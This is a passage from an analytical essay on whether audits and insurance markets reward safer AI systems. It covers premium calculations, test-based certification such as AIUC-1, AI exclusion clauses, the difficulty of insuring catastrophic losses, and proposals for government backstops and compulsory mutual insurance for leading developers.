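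Procedural audits can turn into box-ticking, as Brundage and colleagues warn, and a developer could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. Audits would be most useful to investors where test results, if accurate, can support an estimate of the failure rate. If an auditor confirmed that a developer had run 30,000 independent trials of a stated kind without a failure and had left none out, an investor could safely use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate in such cases. Without the audit, the investor would have to take the developer's word for the number of trials and the absence of failures.

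## Do insurers charge less for safer AI?

Insurers usually have more to lose from a false safety claim than auditors or the makers of scorecards. They also have to set a premium based on how safe they think a customer is, so insurance is the most direct way to reward safe behaviour with money. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, insurers gain from reducing risk as well as measuring it. Preventing accidents reduces the claims they pay, and lower risk lets them attract customers with lower premiums.

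No insurer appears to have published evidence that a better AI safety result lowered a premium. In 2026, many insurers secured the right to stop covering AI altogether.

### How an insurer sets a premium

The calculation starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its cost. The insurer then adds enough to cover its expenses and profit:

premium = expected loss / (1 − share of the premium for expenses and profit)

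Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim. The expected loss is $100,000. If expenses and profit take 35% of the premium, the premium is $100,000 / 0.65, or about $154,000. A control that halved the chance of a claim, such as a rule that a person must approve large payments, would save the company about $77,000 a year.

The insurer would give that discount only if it were sure that the control worked. If it saw a 40% chance that the control halves claims and a 60% chance that it does nothing, the expected loss would be $80,000 and the discount only about $31,000. The company's reason to adopt the control therefore depends on what the insurer can verify:

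| Company's insurance | Yearly gain from the control |
|---|---|
| None, and the company can afford the claim | $50,000 |
| Same premium with or without the control | nothing |
| Discount from an insurer that is 40% sure | $31,000 |
| Discount from an insurer that is certain | $77,000 |

If the control cost $40,000 a year, an uninsured company would buy it, but a company whose insurer was only 40% sure would not. Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for the loss, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers limit this problem by making customers pay the first part of each loss, but they can reverse it only if they can tell careful customers from careless ones.

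Claims records are a slow way to find out whether a safety control reduces claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in the share of customers who claim each year, an insurer would have to follow about 2,300 customers with the control and 2,300 without it for a year. By then the agents in the data would be out of date. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. They propose that insurers use test scores in place of the missing claims data, and adjust the premium for each system's safeguards and how it is used. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly uses an agent's observed behaviour and the customers it could harm to estimate losses.

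Fire insurance offers a precedent. The Insurance Services Office, an American company, scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their fire departments, water supply and emergency communications, and property insurers charge less where the score is higher. Insurers can check these scores against a century of fires, but nobody yet knows how closely an AI agent's test score predicts claims.

### Policies that depend on tests

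The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, ties its insurance to a certificate. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars, and that AI needs independent testers too. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements in six areas, according to ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate.

AIUC-1 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 mainly in setting pass marks, which a company must reach in tests that outside evaluators repeat every quarter. It also prescribes particular safeguards, such as filters that check an agent's answers against its sources to prevent hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention hallucinations. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC, though they disclose the conflict and also list AIUC-1's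 drawbacks, such as its burden on companies and its constant changes.

ElevenLabs was the first company to obtain a policy based on the certificate. Its voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, which ElevenLabs says confirmed their robustness. If AIUC spread the tests evenly, each category had about 417. By the rule of three, passing all of them would show only that the failure rate in a category was below about 1 in 140, and ElevenLabs says its technology powers more than three million agents. The certificate clearly helped ElevenLabs get insurance, but the company's announcement gives neither the number of failures nor the premium, so outsiders can't tell whether a better score would have made the insurance cheaper.

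AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Strict tests protect AIUC and its partner insurers from bad risks, but they also lose a sale when a company fails the tests.

Armilla AI, a Canadian firm, sells policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. In January 2026 it raised its coverage limit to $25 million per organisation (Armilla AI, 2026). Its earlier policy with the insurer Chaucer covers hallucinations, declines in model performance, and the cost of defending related lawsuits. According to its Lloyd's profile, Armilla's own model evaluations and audits let it price AI risks accurately. This is a seller's description, and Armilla's published material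 doesn't give premiums for better and worse models.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a simpler kind of cover, aiSure, since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate of 5%, and the policy pays if the system does worse. One policy covers a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself. Suppose such a tool makes 10,000 decisions a month. If its true error rate is 4.9%, its measured rate will exceed 5% by chance in about one month in three. If the true rate is 4%, that will almost never happen. An insurer with reliable tests would have good reason to charge far less to cover a tool with the lower rate, provided that future applicants resemble those in the tests.

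That calculation is possible because ordinary errors are frequent and both sides can count them, just as Swiss Re could count claims against Waymo's cars. But performance cover rewards accuracy, which customers want anyway. A system could meet its error target every month and still be vulnerable to a rare and disastrous attack.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is the nearest precedent for insuring AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a system that works well, in which applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their security and those with better safeguards pay less. But a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, summarised by CSIS, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently.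 Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance more attacks.

Both accounts can be right. An insurer can give a discount for a good answer on a questionnaire without checking whether it is true, and Trout and colleagues note that customers often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. When insurers compete hard, one that requires expensive tests may lose customers to one that requires only a questionnaire. AI insurers could repeat this pattern by giving discounts for certificates, unless their tests predict losses.

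### The spread of exclusions

Most existing business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover the losses it causes. The industry calls this "silent AI". As of March 2026, Trout and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such policies. An insurer that doesn't ask about AI can't charge less to customers who use it carefully.

Many insurers are responding with exclusions, clauses that refuse to cover a named kind of loss. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which also writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, the basic cover against claims from customers and the public. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out their scope:

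| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes harms such as defamation. If a shop used a chatbot to write an advertisement that defamed a rival, either of the first two forms could leave the shop to pay the claim itself.

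The forms define generative AI as a trained system able to create "content or responses", including text, images and code. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach. His example is an AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, causing thousands of identical claims. Lawyers could dispute whether a "pass" verdict counts as a response.

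The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further, with wording that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, report that Berkley has applied what it calls absolute AI exclusions to three kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and cover professional mistakes. They add that other insurers are considering pricing cover by how well a company governs its AI.

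According to CSIS, more than 60 American insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, filed for permission to use AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Approval does not mean an insurer will use an exclusion. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its own, and nobody has a national count of the policies that contain one. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

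CSIS also cites a chart by the insurance broker Aon that lists 14 AI risks under eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That figure exaggerates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover each risk.

An AI exclusion applies to safe and unsafe systems alike, so it doesn't reward evidence of safety. But it leaves the company to bear its own losses, which may make a solvent company more careful than a flat premium would. Exclusions may also create demand for specialist policies that require tests.

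It is unclear how much insurers have lost on AI so far. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, describing "very limited claim activity to date". Brokers earn money when insurers offer cover, so Doyle has a reason to play down the danger. But two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, also think that fears about insuring AI are exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS counters that the cyber market took about 20 years to develop.

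### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Insurers judge new kinds of risk by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, found that generative AI failed three of them outright, including those on the largest possible loss and on how much the customer knows that the insurer doesn't.

The lack of a useful loss history makes these problems worse. AI has cost companies anything from C$812, in Air Canada's chatbot case, to $1.5 billion, in Anthropic's copyright settlement, but no one has yet paid for a catastrophe. If an insurer cannot tell whether the chance of a $10 billion accident is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 per year, the expected annual loss could be $10 million or $100,000. That uncertainty would be far larger than any discount for a careful customer.

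A second difficulty is that many customers may suffer losses at once. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of companies. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies like the one in the first example. If their accidents are independent, about 200 will claim in a typical year, costing the insurer $1 billion, and the annual cost will exceed $1.25 billion less than once in 1,000 years.

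Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and a single defect, with a 2% chance of occurring each year, would make them all claim. The expected loss is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer would need $50 billion available to pay. If the investors who supplied that money wanted an extra 8% a year for putting it at risk, the insurer's annual costs would rise by $4 billion, or $400,000 per customer, which is four times the expected loss.

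Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. An insurer could then reward a business for its own safeguards, such as limits on what an agent may do, but would have little reason to reward it for choosing a safer model. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, because without detailed logs it may be unclear whether the model or the customer's settings caused a loss.

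The third difficulty is that the harm could exceed all the money insurers have. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could just about absorb a loss in the low tens of billions of dollars. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of this difficulty in its prospectus. The company also disclosed that its insurance had not fully covered the copyright settlement, which was large but far smaller than a catastrophic loss.

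OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, less than 0.04% of the $840 billion at which investors valued the company four months later. A policy limit caps an insurer's losses, as limited liability caps shareholders' losses, so an insurer with at most $300 million at stake has little reason to charge less for measures that only make a huge accident less harmful.

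OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive sets money aside for claims, but it gives outsiders no reason to check the parent's safety unless it passes some of the risk to other insurers.

### Four proposals from CSIS

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, argues that the government could make AI easier to insure. He makes four proposals:

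1. A national database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary incidents anonymously and with some legal protection, as American pilots do with near misses. They would have to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure.
2. A working group of state and federal officials to recommend how broad exclusions should be, map what businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each policy covers AI.
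3. A government backstop for catastrophes, modelled on American nuclear insurance. Each company's own insurance would pay first, then a fund paid for by the whole industry, and then the government.
4. Licences for independent organisations that verify AI systems, along with faster work on the standards they would use.

The first and last would help insurers price safety the most. Insurers would need more than a list of incidents, though. To estimate a claim rate, they also need to know how many similar systems ran without an incident, and to price a safeguard, they need to know which systems had it.

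The strongest objection to the fourth proposal comes from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who warns that if developers choose and pay their verifiers, they will shop for lenient ones, as bond issuers did with rating agencies before 2008. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence, that bills in Connecticut and Ohio would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that insurers would still have their own money at risk. Those rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but developers would still pay the verifiers, and that kind of payment mattered a great deal in Gujarat. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this model of verification, paid for the CSIS paper.

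If the government charged too little to cover the largest losses, its backstop would subsidise the riskiest developers. Allen therefore wants the government to pay only after the industry has lost a great deal of its own money, and to wait for better loss data before setting the amounts. Trout and colleagues have suggested possible amounts of about $500 million for private insurance and the low tens of billions for an industry fund.

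### Should developers have to buy insurance?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the most detailed case for compulsory cover. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, though the company did not fund the research. Trout asks when insurance reduces harm overall, given that it also creates moral hazard. He answers that something must already be making companies too careless, and that insurers must be willing and able to correct the problem.

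Trout sees less scope for improvement where a faulty product mainly harms its buyers, because they can switch to another seller. He sees much more in catastrophes that harm outsiders, because the developer may be unable to pay for the damage, rivals press it to hurry, and optimistic founders may underestimate a danger they have never experienced. Insurers could counter these pressures by inspecting developers, refusing to cover reckless ones, charging more for greater risk and funding shared safety research.

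He doubts that the market will do this unaided, since ordinary policies exclude the very catastrophes that matter most. He also thinks a broad requirement to hold some kind of liability insurance would be a mistake. His alternative is a narrow one with several conditions:

- It would apply to the few leading developers and cover only catastrophic risks.
- One specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own.
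- Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a captive.
- The law would preferably make a designated party liable for an accident without anyone having to prove fault.

An insurer with no rivals would not have to relax its standards to keep customers. If the developers it covered also owned it, they would have a reason to watch one another. For example, if five members shared losses equally, a $20 billion accident at one would cost each of the other four $4 billion. Developers also have the expertise to judge one another's precautions, though they would be reluctant to share secrets with competitors.

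Being unable to calculate the right premium matters less for a mutual than for an ordinary insurer, because a mutual that charges too much can return the surplus to its members. It would still have to work out which developers were more dangerous. If it charged them all the same, the most careless would pay too little for their risk and none would save money by becoming safer. To tell them apart, the mutual would need the kind of access to private evidence that METR had at Anthropic, and probably more.

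The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance, modelled on that for nuclear plants. American insurers would not cover those plants at a price the owners could pay until a 1957 law made the government cover the largest losses. Allen considers the comparison imperfect because the United States has roughly 100 commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This is a strong objection to insuring every user this way, but a weaker one to Trout's plan, which covers only a handful of developers. Even under that plan, investigators would have to trace scattered losses back to one model.

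Trout also considers the political influence of insurers and the danger that compulsory insurance would crowd out direct regulation, because legislators might assume that insurers were already managing the problem. Allen acknowledges a related concern, that insurers are responsible for their own losses but not accountable to voters. A mutual would have a further conflict of interest, because the developers that owned it would set their own safety rules. They would have good reason to prevent losses they had to share, but much less reason to prevent harm beyond the policy limit. Trout and colleagues accept that no insurer could pay out after human extinction, but suggest that covering smaller disasters linked to that risk may help to control it.
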